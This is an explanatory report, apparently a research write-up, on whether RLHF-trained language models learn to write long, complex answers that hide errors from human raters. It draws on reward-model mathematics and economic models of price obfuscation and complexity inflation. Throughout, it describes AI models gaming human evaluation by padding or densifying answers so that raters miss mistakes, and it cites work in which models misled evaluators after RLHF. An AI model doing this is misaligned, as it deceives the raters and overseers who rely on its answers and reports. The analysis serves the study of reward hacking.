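# Obfuscation, Verbosity and Length Bias in AI Answers Judged by Human Raters

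## How ratings train models and why length might hide errors

Obfuscation is any feature of a message or an offer that makes it harder to inspect and benefits its sender for that reason. Economists use the idea to explain why a seller might hide a price among surcharges and conditions. It may also apply to chatbots. Developers adjust large language models (programs that write text by predicting it piece by piece) to fit human ratings, and the adjusted models tend to write longer answers with more headings, lists and bold type. Raters have often preferred those answers, perhaps because longer answers are more helpful. But mistakes may also be harder to spot in long answers, in which case some of the higher ratings come from raters missing mistakes.

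### From ratings to a score

The usual way to adjust a model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models, describes what became the standard procedure. A team of about 40 contractors wrote sample answers for a language model to imitate. They then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Records of which of two answers someone judged better are called preference data, and a rater is a person who makes such judgments, for training or evaluation.

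In an invented example, a user asks a model what a jacket cost before a 20% discount brought it down to $80. The right answer is $100, but the model produces two answers that are both wrong. The short one adds 20% of $80, which is $16, to $80 and gets $96. The long one reaches the same $96 in two hundred words. It explains what a percentage discount is, mentions that many shops add sales tax after the discount, works through the sum in numbered steps and ends with a "check" that subtracts 16 from 96 to get back to 80. Both answers mistakenly take 20% of the reduced price instead of the original one. Ten raters compare the two, and seven prefer the long one.

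It is not unusual for raters to choose between two wrong answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) points out that the "chosen" answer in preference data is often only better than the alternative shown, not correct.

Raters can judge only a limited number of answers, so training needs a stand-in that can score any new one. That stand-in is the reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that returns a single number for a prompt and an answer. The common way to fit it uses the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

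$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$, and $P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$ is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding five points to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a chance of about 73%.

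Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the answer the rater preferred and $y_l$ is the one the rater rejected. In the jacket example, the long answer won seven votes out of ten, so the best fit scores it $\ln(7/3)$, or about 0.85 points, above the other answer.

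That 0.85 does not include the reasons for the seven raters' votes. If long answers win often enough, for whatever reason, the reward model can learn to reward length itself. Collecting more votes does not fix this. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and random disagreement of that kind averages out over many comparisons, but a habit that raters share does not. Two raters who overlook the same slip also count as agreeing. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) draw a causal diagram in which length affects the rater's verdict separately from the answer's true merit. They class the resulting error as one that extra data cannot remove.

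### From a score to a habit

The language model in training is the policy. It writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an update makes answers with high scores more probable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

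The policy is $\pi$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and the policy's answers to them. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally the policy before this stage of training. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly this drift is penalized. The penalty exists because a reward model is accurate only for text that resembles its training data.

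Three algorithms do most of this work:

- PPO (proximal policy optimization) samples answers, compares their scores with the forecast of a second network, and limits how far each update can move the policy.
- DPO (direct preference optimization) skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy straight from the pairs, so that preferred answers become more probable relative to rejected ones.
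- GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops PPO's second network and compares each answer's score with the average for several answers to the same prompt.

A mild lean among raters can turn into a strong habit in the policy. Rafailov and colleagues give an exact formula for the policy that maximises the training objective. It multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, then rescales the results to add up to one. In the jacket example, where seven votes out of ten went to the long answer, the odds of the long answer against the short one grow by a factor of $e^{0.85/\beta}$. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) sets $\beta$ to 0.1 in its DPO runs, which would make the factor $(7/3)^{10}$, or roughly 4,800. A model that used to write one long answer for every hundred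 short ones would end up writing about 48 long answers for every short one. Actual training may fall far short of this optimum, so the figure is a limit rather than a forecast.

RLHF is no longer the only method used at this stage of training. For mathematics and code, developers also use rewards that a program can verify. If the program checks only the result, a wrong one earns nothing, however persuasive it is. The worry about obfuscation applies when the reward comes from a person's judgment or from a model of that judgment. Those models are common partly because they are cheap. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human preference costs a dollar or more, while one from an AI judge (a language model that compares answers in a rater's place) costs less than a cent.

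### Why a longer answer may win

The seven raters who chose the long answer about the jacket could have had quite different reasons.

Some raters may have found the longer answer more useful, since the remark about sales tax is true and somebody pricing a jacket might want to know it. Such a rater can notice that $96 is wrong, mark both answers down for it and still prefer the longer one. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, grant that length may be a legitimate thing to optimise because it can go with informativeness, though in two of their three settings they traced most of the gain in reward to longer output. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, split an answer's success into "desirability", which covers things like correctness and consistency and does not depend on length, and "information mass", which grows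 with length. They found that length alone was not enough to win, because an answer pasted three times over, which adds words but no information, lost to the original more often than it won. However, the judge was GPT-4, not a person, and information mass is an entropy measure of how much an answer contains, which does not test whether any of it is true.

Other raters may never have reached the arithmetic. They may have seen the numbered steps and the check at the end, and taken so much visible work as a sign that the answer was probably right. Lambert explains the wordiness of RLHF models this way, saying that longer answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to people who evaluate them quickly. He does not report an experiment that tests this explanation. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that paying raters per example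 gives them an incentive to cut corners. A rater who goes by appearances does not look for the error, so it need not be harder to find in the long answer than in the short one. The same padding would have helped a correct answer just as much.

The remaining raters did look at the reasoning. In the short answer, "20% of 80" is half of the argument, and a careful reader may well ask why the discount is a share of 80. In the long answer, the same step is one of perhaps fifteen statements. Most of the others are true, and the closing check appears to confirm the result, although 20% off $96 actually leaves $76.80. A rater who catches the slip in the short version but misses it in the long one will prefer the long version because it hid the slip. Only this case is obfuscation, because the extra words make it harder to find the error in the justification, meaning the reasoning, evidence or explanation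 that a model gives in support of its answer. Density, the amount a reader must work through per line, could have the same effect. The flaw in the check would be no easier to spot if the model squeezed the check into one line of symbols. Readers can also miss errors even when they make an effort to find them. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations* cites a 2022 experiment in which people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries.

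The distinction between judging an answer by its appearance and failing to find its error is not always clear, because a rater may skim an answer precisely because it is long. If the rater would have read a short answer properly, the length made the answer harder to check, which fits the definition of obfuscation. If the rater would have skimmed either version, length served only as a sign of quality. An experiment can separate the two cases by keeping the error fixed, varying the length at random, and counting how many raters find the error under ordinary working conditions.

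The explanations also differ in where the extra approval lands. Suppose that raters approve every right answer and reject exactly those wrong answers whose errors they notice. Let $q$ be the share of answers that are wrong, and let $d$ be the error detection rate, the share of wrong answers that raters recognise as wrong. If lengthening the answers lowers $d$ from $d_{\text{short}}$ to $d_{\text{long}}$, overall approval rises by

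$$q\,(d_{\text{short}} - d_{\text{long}})$$

If one answer in five is wrong and detection falls from 70% to 40%, approval rises by six percentage points. The whole increase comes from raters accepting wrong answers as right. Approval of right answers does not change, because they contain no errors to hide. If raters treat length as a sign of quality, or if longer answers add real content, approval of right answers should rise too. The formula also implies that hiding errors raises approval most where errors are common, so it should affect training most on hard questions, where raters most need help.

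### Strategic without intent

Strategic complexity is complexity that exists because it benefits the sender. In the economists' models, a seller chooses it, but training can produce it without the policy needing to represent the rater or plan to confuse anyone. The policy writes answers of varying length, partly by chance, and some of its wrong answers contain errors that raters would miss. If the reward model has learned the raters' judgments, those answers score higher than wrong answers with obvious errors. The update then makes the features shared by high-scoring answers more likely, and the cycle repeats.

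Lambert calls the general pattern over-optimization, in which a policy's reward keeps rising after its answers have stopped improving. His examples include verbose, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful.

Finding no deceptive plan in a model's reasoning could therefore be weak evidence that its long answers aren't strategic. The test is whether the answers would still be long if raters caught the errors anyway. They often would be, since a model may write at length because it imitated long sample answers or because the user asked for detail, and neither reason is strategic in this sense.

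### The claim in four links

The claim that long justifications work as obfuscation is a chain, and any of its links could fail:

1. Raters or reward models favour length. More exactly, they show length bias, a preference for longer answers beyond what their quality warrants.
2. Training on their verdicts therefore lengthens the policy's answers.
3. Greater length or density lowers the error detection rate.
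4. The gain in approval falls mainly on wrong answers.

Zhao and colleagues describe the first half of this chain as the standard diagnosis: human raters disproportionately favour longer outputs, reward models exploit that preference, and policies become verbose. If raters still found errors just as easily, the extra length would waste reading time but would not be obfuscation. And if length raised approval as much for right answers as for wrong ones, missed errors would look more like a side effect of the preference for length than the reason length is rewarded.

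*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports an experiment in which people evaluated a model's answers before and after RLHF. After RLHF, 71% and 76% of evaluators made more mistakes in two question-answering set-ups, and 90% did in a programming one. Evaluators in the question-answering set-ups used their full three minutes both before and after, so they were not putting in less effort. But the experiment compared whole models and did not vary length by itself, so it does not show whether length contributed to the extra mistakes.

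## Why sellers make prices hard to inspect

Banks scatter their fees over long schedules, and mattress manufacturers give the same mattress a different name in each shop that sells it. In theory, such obfuscation should not work on sensible buyers. They will assume that a price they cannot see is high, so any seller whose price is lower than they fear gains by showing it. The economists Grossman and Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981.

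Sellers as a group have reason to make prices hard to inspect, because buyers then compare fewer of them. But sellers who could agree to do this could just as well agree to charge more, so the group's interest doesn't explain why one seller would obscure its own price without such an agreement. *A search cost model of obfuscation* (Ellison and Wolitzky, 2012) offers two explanations, neither of which requires buyers to be foolish.

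### A hidden delay

In the model, several firms sell the same good. Some shoppers know every firm's price without searching, perhaps because they follow the market anyway. The others visit firms one at a time, in random order, and each visit takes time. They can stop after any visit and buy from the cheapest firm they have seen.

A shopper needs $\tau + t_i$ minutes to learn firm $i$'s price. The unavoidable part, $\tau$, covers tasks such as travelling to the shop or loading its web page. The firm chooses $t_i$, and can raise it by adding screens before the final price or telling its salespeople to talk longer before quoting. Shoppers know how much delay to expect in the market as a whole, but they learn a particular firm's delay only by experiencing it.

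Shopping for a total of $t$ minutes costs $g(t)$. A shopper who has already spent $t_0$ minutes, and whose best quote so far is $p_0$, makes another visit if the expected extra cost is smaller than the expected gain:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[g(t_0+\tau+t) - g(t_0)\big] < \int_{\underline{p}}^{p_0} D(p)\,F(p)\,dp$$

Here $D(p)$ is the quantity the shopper would buy at price $p$, $F(p)$ is the chance that a firm charges $p$ or less, and $\underline{p}$ is the lowest price that any firm charges. If the shopper wants exactly one unit, the right-hand side is the average saving from one more quote. A firm cannot change what its rivals charge, but it may be able to raise the left-hand side by wasting the shopper's time.

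### Tired shoppers

One way to do that relies on $g$ being strictly convex, which means that each extra minute of shopping is more of a burden than the minute before. This is plausible if people give up their least valuable free time first.

Suppose the cost of a shopper's time, in dollars, is the square of the total minutes spent divided by 100. A first visit of ten minutes costs $1. Twenty minutes cost $4, so a second ten-minute visit adds $3. If the first firm adds five minutes of delay, the shopper has spent fifteen minutes, or $2.25, by the time the quote arrives. Another ten minutes would bring the total to $6.25, so the second visit now adds $4, although the second firm has done nothing. If time cost a flat ten cents a minute, the second visit would add $1 with or without the delay.

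That extra dollar is useful to the highest-priced firm in the market, which already charges as much as it can without sending shoppers on to a second visit. With five minutes of delay, it can charge $1 more and still keep them. It loses nobody else, because the shoppers who know every price were already buying elsewhere. Ellison and Wolitzky call a small increase in both price and delay a "double deviation". No top price is stable while this move is profitable, so the top price has to be the monopoly price, the one a firm would charge if it had no competitors. The cost curve can be almost straight, since even a tiny profitable step rules out a lower top price.

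The effect on prices can be large. Imagine two shops selling a phone charger that costs them nothing to supply and that every shopper values at $30. Half the shoppers know both prices, and the other half face the time costs above, with an unavoidable ten minutes per visit. If the shops could not add delay, Ellison and Wolitzky's formulas would put prices between $2.22 and $6.66, with an average of $3.66. If the shops can add delay for free, prices run from $10 to $30 and average $16.48. The chance that a shop charges $p$ or less is then

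$$F(p) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{30}{p} - 1\right)$$

The shops pick their prices at random because a rival could undercut any predictable price. At $30, a shop sells only to the quarter of all shoppers who know only its price. At $10, it also sells to the half who know both prices. Either way, it earns $7.50 per shopper in the market.

For these prices to last, a shopper who hears a quote of $30 must be willing to pay it. Another visit would save $13.52 on average, so it has to cost at least that much, which works out at 21.2 minutes or more per visit. Visits also can't take more than 36.8 minutes, or the shoppers who have to search would not make even one. If both shops add the same delay, it has to fill the gap:

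| Unavoidable minutes per visit | Delay the shops add | Total minutes per visit | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.2 to 31.8 | 21.2 to 36.8 | $10 to $30 |
| 10 | 11.2 to 26.8 | 21.2 to 36.8 | $10 to $30 |
| 25 | 0 to 11.8 | 25 to 36.8 | $10 to $30 |

Ellison and Wolitzky prove that when delay costs firms nothing, obfuscation must occur in equilibrium unless search is already so burdensome that shoppers would pay the highest price anyway. The shops with 25 unavoidable minutes are in that position, so they don't need to add any delay.

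Now suppose better technology cuts the unavoidable time from 25 minutes to 10. Prices do not change. If the shops add as little delay as they can get away with before and after, shoppers save 3.8 of a possible 15 minutes per visit. In the working-paper version of *A Search Cost Model of Obfuscation*, Ellison and Wolitzky (2009) concluded that changes in obfuscation at least partly offset changes in search costs, so easier search need not make a market more competitive. In the published version, they consider a complete lack of effect on prices too extreme to be realistic, partly because data on internet retailers suggest that some shoppers still search effectively.

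### Misleading evidence about the next visit

The other explanation, signal-jamming, works even when shoppers mind every minute equally. It assumes shoppers don't know how long an inspection takes when the firm doesn't stall. A visit lasts $\tau + \theta + t_i$ minutes, where $\theta$ is unknown but the same at every firm. The shopper observes only the total, so a slow visit could mean that this firm is stalling or that all such visits are slow.

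Suppose a builder's quote takes an hour on average without stalling, and homeowners expect every builder to stall for 20 minutes. A homeowner whose first quote takes 80 minutes concludes that pricing the job took an hour, and expects the next quote to take 80 minutes too. If the first builder secretly stalls for 40 minutes instead, the quote takes 100 minutes. The homeowner attributes the extra time to the job, expects the next quote to take 100 minutes too, and is more willing to accept the first one.

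In equilibrium, the delay fools nobody, because homeowners know how much to expect and subtract it. Builders still have to keep delaying, because a builder who skipped the usual 20 minutes would lead the homeowner to believe that quotes are quick and that a second one is worth getting.

Signal-jamming also tends to produce more delay than firms need, because they must add enough to prevent a second visit even when $\theta$ is at its minimum, and it is nearly always higher. This can hurt the firms themselves, because shoppers who expect very long visits will begin searching only if they also expect lower prices, so the equilibria with the highest prices disappear. Under Ellison and Wolitzky's assumptions, shoppers are still worse off, since the lost time outweighs the lower prices.

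### Which firms delay most

When delay costs firms nothing, the convex-cost model does not determine which firms use the most of it. When delay costs them something, firms add only as much as they need. In the charger example, a shopper quoted $10 would gain nothing from a second visit. One quoted $20 would save $4.60 on average, and one quoted $30 would save $13.52, so the more expensive shop has more reason to delay shoppers.

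Ellison and Wolitzky show that if delay is cheap enough, and the cost of an extra minute rises without limit, firms with the lowest prices add no delay and the rest add more delay the higher their price. This is why the working paper says that higher markups *usually* go with more obfuscation. In a numerical example with four firms and somewhat different costs, firms in one price range below the top added no delay, because preventing shoppers from making a second visit would have cost more than it earned.

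The models leave out shoppers' ability to walk out before they learn the price, which limits delay in practice. Ellison and Wolitzky point out that Bank of America would not benefit from cutting its customer service staff to one person, however much it saved, because callers would hang up.

### When one firm's obfuscation helps its rival

Wilson (2008), in *Ordered Search and Equilibrium Obfuscation*, drops the assumption that delay is hidden and lets shoppers know in advance which firm is costly to search. Wilson shows that a firm can still profit from being costly to search, because it can benefit when some shoppers avoid it.

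Suppose the two charger shops first commit to how much time shoppers must spend searching them, and then set prices. Half the shoppers mind spending time and half do not. If searching either shop takes no time, the shops undercut each other until the price reaches zero, which is what a charger costs them in this example. One shop can prevent this by making a visit take up time worth at least $9.21 to the shoppers who mind. Those shoppers then buy from the shop that is still easy to search, so it can charge a lot and has less reason to cut its price for everyone else. The awkward shop can then compete for the other shoppers at a price above zero. Prices average $25.40 at the easy shop and $20.79 at the awkward one. The easy shop earns $15 per shopper in the market and the awkward shop $7.50, where both would otherwise have earned nothing.

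In this model the obfuscating shop is the cheaper one, the reverse of Ellison and Wolitzky's usual pattern. Wilson's real-world example is Direct Line, a British car insurer that withdrew from all price comparison sites, advertised the withdrawal heavily and kept a low-price strategy. The mechanism works only if shops commit to their search costs before they set prices. If they chose both at the same time, a shop that obfuscated could not induce its rival to charge more, and the equilibrium with free search and zero prices would survive.

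In both of these models, shoppers learn the price of any firm they visit. In *Strategic price complexity in retail financial markets* (Carlin, 2009), complexity instead prevents some consumers from learning prices at all, which gives firms market power. As competition increases in Carlin's model, firms tend to add complexity rather than make their prices clearer.

In other work, competition can reduce obfuscation. In Ellison and Wolitzky's convex-cost model, adding firms reduces obfuscation once there are enough of them, though a monopolist would have no reason to obfuscate at all. Carlin and Manso (2009), in *Obfuscation, Learning, and the Evolution of Investor Sophistication*, also find that competition reduces it. In *Price Complexity in Laboratory Markets*, a report from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), more competition generally reduced the harm from complex prices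 but did not eliminate it. Competition may help, but none of this is evidence that it reliably makes prices clear.

A simpler possibility is that some buyers never think about part of the price. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) describes a hotel that spends $100 on supplying a room, charges $80 for it and earns the other $20 from extras such as parking and phone calls. A rival could warn customers about the extras and charge the full $100 up front. But customers who heed the warning can book the $80 room and avoid the extras at an inconvenience worth $10, for a total of $90. The rival would win no business by warning them, so it has no reason to do so.

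### From shoppers to raters

A model's answer is a little like a product whose quality takes time to inspect. The delay in Ellison and Wolitzky's model could be the time needed to learn a product's quality instead of its price. Their assumption that sellers can add delay at little cost also fits, since a policy loses little reward by adding words unless developers penalise length. Raters presumably tire as shoppers do. They can see an answer's length at a glance, as shoppers can see search costs in Wilson's model, but may discover its density only by working through the text.

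The main mechanism is harder to apply to AI answers. Ellison and Wolitzky's shopper knows the price exactly after a slow visit, and the delay benefits the seller because it discourages her from looking elsewhere. The concern with long answers is that a rater will miss an error in the answer on the screen, which is closer to Carlin's buyers who never become informed. Wilson warns against treating his search costs as difficulty of understanding, partly because a consumer can buy a product without fully working out its price. A rater can likewise vote without fully checking an answer. These models show how a sender can benefit from using up an inspector's time, but they give no direct evidence that length lowers the error detection rate.

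Raters often see two answers side by side, so there is no second visit to discourage. If they have a fixed time per item, the effect of extra length depends on how they divide that time. A rater with four minutes might give each answer two, so the longer answer gets less scrutiny per line and its errors are more likely to be missed. But a rater who works carefully through the longer answer first may have only a minute left for the shorter one, whose errors are then more likely to be missed. Both of Wilson's shops gain when one is hard to inspect, but two answers cannot both gain, because a vote for one is a vote against the other.

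Shoppers also have more reason than raters to be careful. A shopper keeps whatever she saves by looking further, whereas a rater isn't buying anything and gains nothing from finding the better answer unless the employer rewards accuracy. A shopper who loses patience can also punish the seller by leaving without buying. An impatient rater usually still has to give a verdict, and may choose the answer that looked thorough. Models of a judge who must approve or reject a proposal fit rating better than models of shoppers do.

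In the shopping models, obfuscation offsets easier search. This suggests that if raters get more time per item, longer answers could use up part of it, though none of the models derives this result for raters.

A small calculation shows how it could happen. Suppose a wrong answer has $L$ lines, one of them flawed. The rater has time to check $m$ lines and no clue to where the flaw is, so the error detection rate is $m/L$. Each line also costs the policy a small amount of score, $c$, perhaps because raters dislike reading or because developers penalise length. The policy's expected score is then

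$$1 - \frac{m}{L} - cL$$

which is highest at $L = \sqrt{m/c}$. At that length, raters detect the error with probability $\sqrt{mc}$. Doubling the rater's time doubles $m$, but it multiplies the detection rate by only about 1.4, because the best length grows by the same factor.

With $c = 1/160$ and a rater who checks five lines a minute, a two-minute limit makes 40 lines the best length, and raters catch a quarter of the errors. If the limit rises to four minutes and answers stay at 40 lines, raters catch half. If further training adjusts the length, answers grow to about 57 lines and raters catch 35%. When the limit is above eight minutes, padding hurts the answer more than hiding the error helps it, so a very short answer does better.

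Carlin and Manso found a similar reversal in a model of a financial firm that keeps changing its products so that customers' knowledge goes out of date. If customers learn slowly, helping them learn slightly faster makes the firm change its products more often. If they already learn fast, further help can make the changes less frequent. Giving raters a little more time might therefore lengthen answers, while giving them much more might shorten them.

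The offset can appear only if developers train the model again on the new ratings. If raters evaluate a finished model just once, its answers cannot adapt, so raters should get the full benefit of the extra time. To test this directly, researchers could train copies of the same model on ratings collected under different time limits, then compare how long the models' answers become and how many errors raters still miss.

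## When complexity persuades a judge who must approve or reject

Auditors and journal referees, like raters, approve or reject a claim after checking it as much as time allows. Economists study this as a game between a sender, who knows something about the quality of a product, and a receiver, who decides whether to accept it. The argument that sensible buyers will assume a hidden price is high also implies that needless complexity should not persuade a receiver who thinks it through.

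### Complexity as bad news

Suppose ten people are selling vans worth $1,000, $2,000 and so on up to $10,000. Each seller knows what their van is worth and can prove it with a free inspection report. If nobody showed a report, buyers would offer the average value, $5,500, so the five sellers with better vans would show theirs. Buyers would realise that the remaining vans are worth $3,000 on average, so the owners of the $4,000 and $5,000 vans would show their reports too. The owner of the $3,000 van would follow, then the owner of the $2,000 van, until buyers could tell that the only van without a report is worth $1,000. Economists call this unravelling. Grossman made this argument, as did Milgrom (1981) in *Good News and Bad News*.

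Suppose a model can justify any right answer in four steps. If it did so, raters could quickly confirm its right answers, and its twenty-step answers would mostly be wrong. A rater who understood this would be suspicious of answers that were longer and harder to check than necessary, so padding would lose votes.

That conclusion depends on conditions that rating often fails to meet. The rater has to know how long a good answer to the question needs to be. She also has to draw the right inference from any excess length, which many receivers failed to do in a laboratory test with complex reports. And a plain answer has to prove its own quality, as the inspection report does for a van, but a short wrong answer can look just like a short right one to a rater who doesn't know the subject.

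### Good and bad senders who look the same

*Complicating to Persuade?* (Perez-Richet and Prady, 2012) drops the assumption that simplicity proves quality. In its model, a sender has a good or a bad product, wants a certifier to approve it, and chooses how complex to make the report. The certifier sees how complex the report is, decides how well to understand it, forms an impression that may be mistaken, and approves the product if the impression is good enough. Each further improvement in understanding takes more effort when the report is complex, so the certifier chooses to understand less.

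Bad senders can match any level of complexity that good senders choose, and they would copy simple reports as readily as elaborate ones. Both end up at the same level, so the certifier learns nothing about quality from the complexity itself. Many levels could be stable in this way. Perez-Richet and Prady select the one that good senders like best, because bad senders must match it or reveal that they are bad.

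One might expect good senders to prefer clarity, since it makes them easier to recognise. But the certifier also adjusts how strict to be, and this can favour complexity. Let $p$ be the share of products that are good, $\omega_v$ the loss from approving a bad one and $\omega_r$ the loss from rejecting a good one. Before reading anything, the certifier leans towards approval if

$$(1-p)\,\omega_v < p\,\omega_r$$

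A certifier who leans toward approval and understands very little has no strong reason to change her mind, so she rejects only if her impression is terrible.

Perez-Richet and Prady give formulas for a case in which impressions follow a normal distribution. A good product produces an impression that averages $a$, and a bad one produces an impression that averages $-a$, both with a standard deviation of one. A higher $a$ means better understanding. The certifier approves when the impression is above

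$$\hat\sigma = \frac{1}{2a}\ln\frac{(1-p)\,\omega_v}{p\,\omega_r}$$

If 60% of products are good and the two mistakes are equally costly, the formulas give these results:

| Understanding ($a$) | Impression needed | Good products approved | Bad products approved | All products approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.01 | 89% | 79% | 85% |
| 0.45 | −0.45 | 82% | 50% | 69% |
| 1 | −0.20 | 89% | 21% | 62% |
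| 2 | −0.10 | 98% | 3% | 60% |

Good senders do as well with a certifier who understands almost nothing as with one who understands fairly well. They do worst when the certifier's level of understanding is 0.45, because the certifier is then attentive enough to be strict but still makes many mistakes. If the certifier can't get above 0.45 even with a simple report, any further loss of understanding helps good senders as well as bad ones. Both kinds of sender therefore make their reports more complex than a good product would naturally require, which Perez-Richet and Prady call complexity inflation. If complexity carries no penalty, they use as much of it as they can.

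The result reverses if the certifier leans towards rejection. When only 40% of products are good, a certifier with an understanding of 0.2 approves 21% of the good ones, and one with an understanding of 1 approves 79%. Good senders then simplify, and bad senders have to copy them.

Language models may reach the same situation without any strategy. A policy often can't distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones, so it may write both in much the same style. Perez-Richet and Prady's selection rule favours whatever suits good senders best, but training rewards approval whether the answer is right or wrong. The relevant column of the table is therefore the last one, where overall approval falls steadily as understanding improves. Training would thus favour complexity even where good senders in the game would choose clarity.

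When 40% of products are good, overall approval instead rises from 15% to 38% as understanding improves from 0.2 to 1. The earlier point that hiding errors helps most where errors are common applies to raters who approve whatever they cannot fault. But a rater who knows that most answers on a topic are wrong will reject the ones she cannot follow, so the policy gets more approval by being clear.

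All of this assumes that the certifier can see how complex a report is. If she can't, good and bad senders no longer need to choose the same complexity. Perez-Richet and Prady find that if she also leans towards approval, bad senders always add complexity, while good senders may simplify. Malenko (2020), in discussion slides on another approval model, likewise finds that bad senders have more reason to be complex when they know their own quality and the receiver can't observe complexity. Density is harder to see than length, so it might differ more between right and wrong answers, provided that something in the policy's drafts distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

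### Complexity that informs some readers

Complexity does nothing but hinder understanding in Perez-Richet and Prady's model. A long justification can also contain things that a short one leaves out, and an expert may need them. Aghamolla and Smith (2022), in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, allow for both possibilities. In their model, a company manager has to report some news to investors and wants the share price to be as high as possible. Some of the investors are sophisticated. The manager can write one of three reports:

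- A simple report is readable by everyone but may lose the information in the process of simplifying it.
- An informative complex report tells sophisticated investors everything and other investors nothing.
- An obfuscated report looks just as complex but often contains nothing useful even to sophisticated investors.

In one of Aghamolla and Smith's numerical illustrations, half the investors are sophisticated, a simple report informs investors 30% of the time, and an obfuscated report informs sophisticated investors 30% of the time. The average investor therefore has a 50% chance of learning the news from an informative complex report, 30% from a simple one and 15% from an obfuscated one. Suppose the news is that each share is worth $10 less than investors thought. Before investors draw any conclusions from the kind of report, the price falls by an average of $5 after an informative complex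 report, $3 after a simple one and $1.50 after an obfuscated one. If each share is worth $10 more, the price rises by the same amounts.

Managers with very good news therefore write complex, informative reports, those with very bad news obfuscate, and those in between write simple reports. A manager with moderately bad news could soften the reaction further by obfuscating, but sophisticated investors would notice and suspect that the news was very bad.

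Unravelling does not occur, partly because some managers have no choice about how they report. Regulation may force a manager to write at length, or the firm may be bad at explaining itself, so investors can't be sure that an obscure report comes from a manager with something to hide. AI answers can also be long for innocent reasons, such as the model having learned to imitate long sample answers.

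Unsophisticated investors can't tell the two kinds of complex report apart. If complex reports can inform the average investor better than simple ones, there is always an equilibrium in which share prices fall on average after simple reports and rise after complex ones. A reader who assumed that complexity meant bad news would be wrong more often than right there, if good and bad news are equally common. But if simple reports inform the average investor better, managers with good news write simply, and complexity is a bad sign, much as the unravelling argument predicts.

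Aghamolla and Smith also looked for this pattern in 203,749 quarterly observations of companies from 1994 to 2019. They used the change in a company's share price around its earnings announcement as a proxy for the manager's private news, and measured the complexity of its quarterly report with readability formulas and counts such as words per paragraph. Companies with the largest price rises and the largest falls both wrote more complex reports than companies in the middle. The pattern was stronger where institutional investors owned more of the shares, as the model predicts. It remained after they controlled for the complexity of analysts' questions on conference calls, which should reflect how complicated the business is.

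They describe this analysis as exploratory, and it can't establish why any particular report was complex. A company with extreme results may have more to explain. The differences were also small. The average score on the Fog index, which combines sentence length and word length, varied by well under half a point around a score of about 19.6. The U shape still matters for research on AI answers, because if the best and worst answers were both long, a straight line fitted to length and correctness could be almost flat even though many of the long answers contained hidden errors.

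*The Good, the Bad, and the Complex* (Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco, 2023) also weakens the case for treating complexity as a sign of low quality. It studies a designer who chooses both the quality and the complexity of a product that a judge can accept or reject. It finds that bad products need not be complex, and that products become both better and more complex when the designer's interests are closer to the judge's. They can be more complex because a judge who trusts the designer has less need to check them.

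*When competence hurts* (2017) adds a receiver who is unsure of her own ability. A rater who gets lost in a proof may not know whether the proof is muddled, the theorem is hard, or she lacks the training to follow it. Her confusion is then weaker evidence against the sender, and the equilibria that senders like best contain as much noise as possible. A more competent receiver can end up with less information than a slightly less competent one.

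Obfuscation also harms honest senders. Aghamolla and Smith show that if managers could not obfuscate, investors would have more information in total, partly because managers with good news could write informative complex reports without arousing suspicion. Similarly, if a developer removed padding from wrong answers, raters might be more willing to trust the long answers that deserve it.

### A rater who checks four steps

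An example invented for this report shows how much it matters how the rater interprets her own checks. As in the earlier calculation about time limits, each wrong answer has one flaw, and the rater can check only part of an answer. Here she checks four of its $n$ steps, picked at random, so the error detection rate is $4/n$. At every length, 60% of answers are right.

If the rater finds no fault, the probability that the answer is right is

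$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{no fault found}) = \frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.4\,(1 - 4/n)}$$

A Bayesian rater, who updates her beliefs by the rules of probability, uses this formula. Suppose she approves an answer only if she is at least 70% sure it is right. A naive rater approves any answer she finds no fault in.

| Steps in the answer | Error detection rate | Belief after finding no fault | Bayesian rater, no fault found | Wrong answers a naive rater approves |
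|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 100% | approves | 0% |
| 10 | 40% | 71% | approves | 60% |
| 11 | 36% | 70% | approves | 64% |
| 12 | 33% | 69% | rejects | 67% |
| 20 | 20% | 65% | rejects | 80% |

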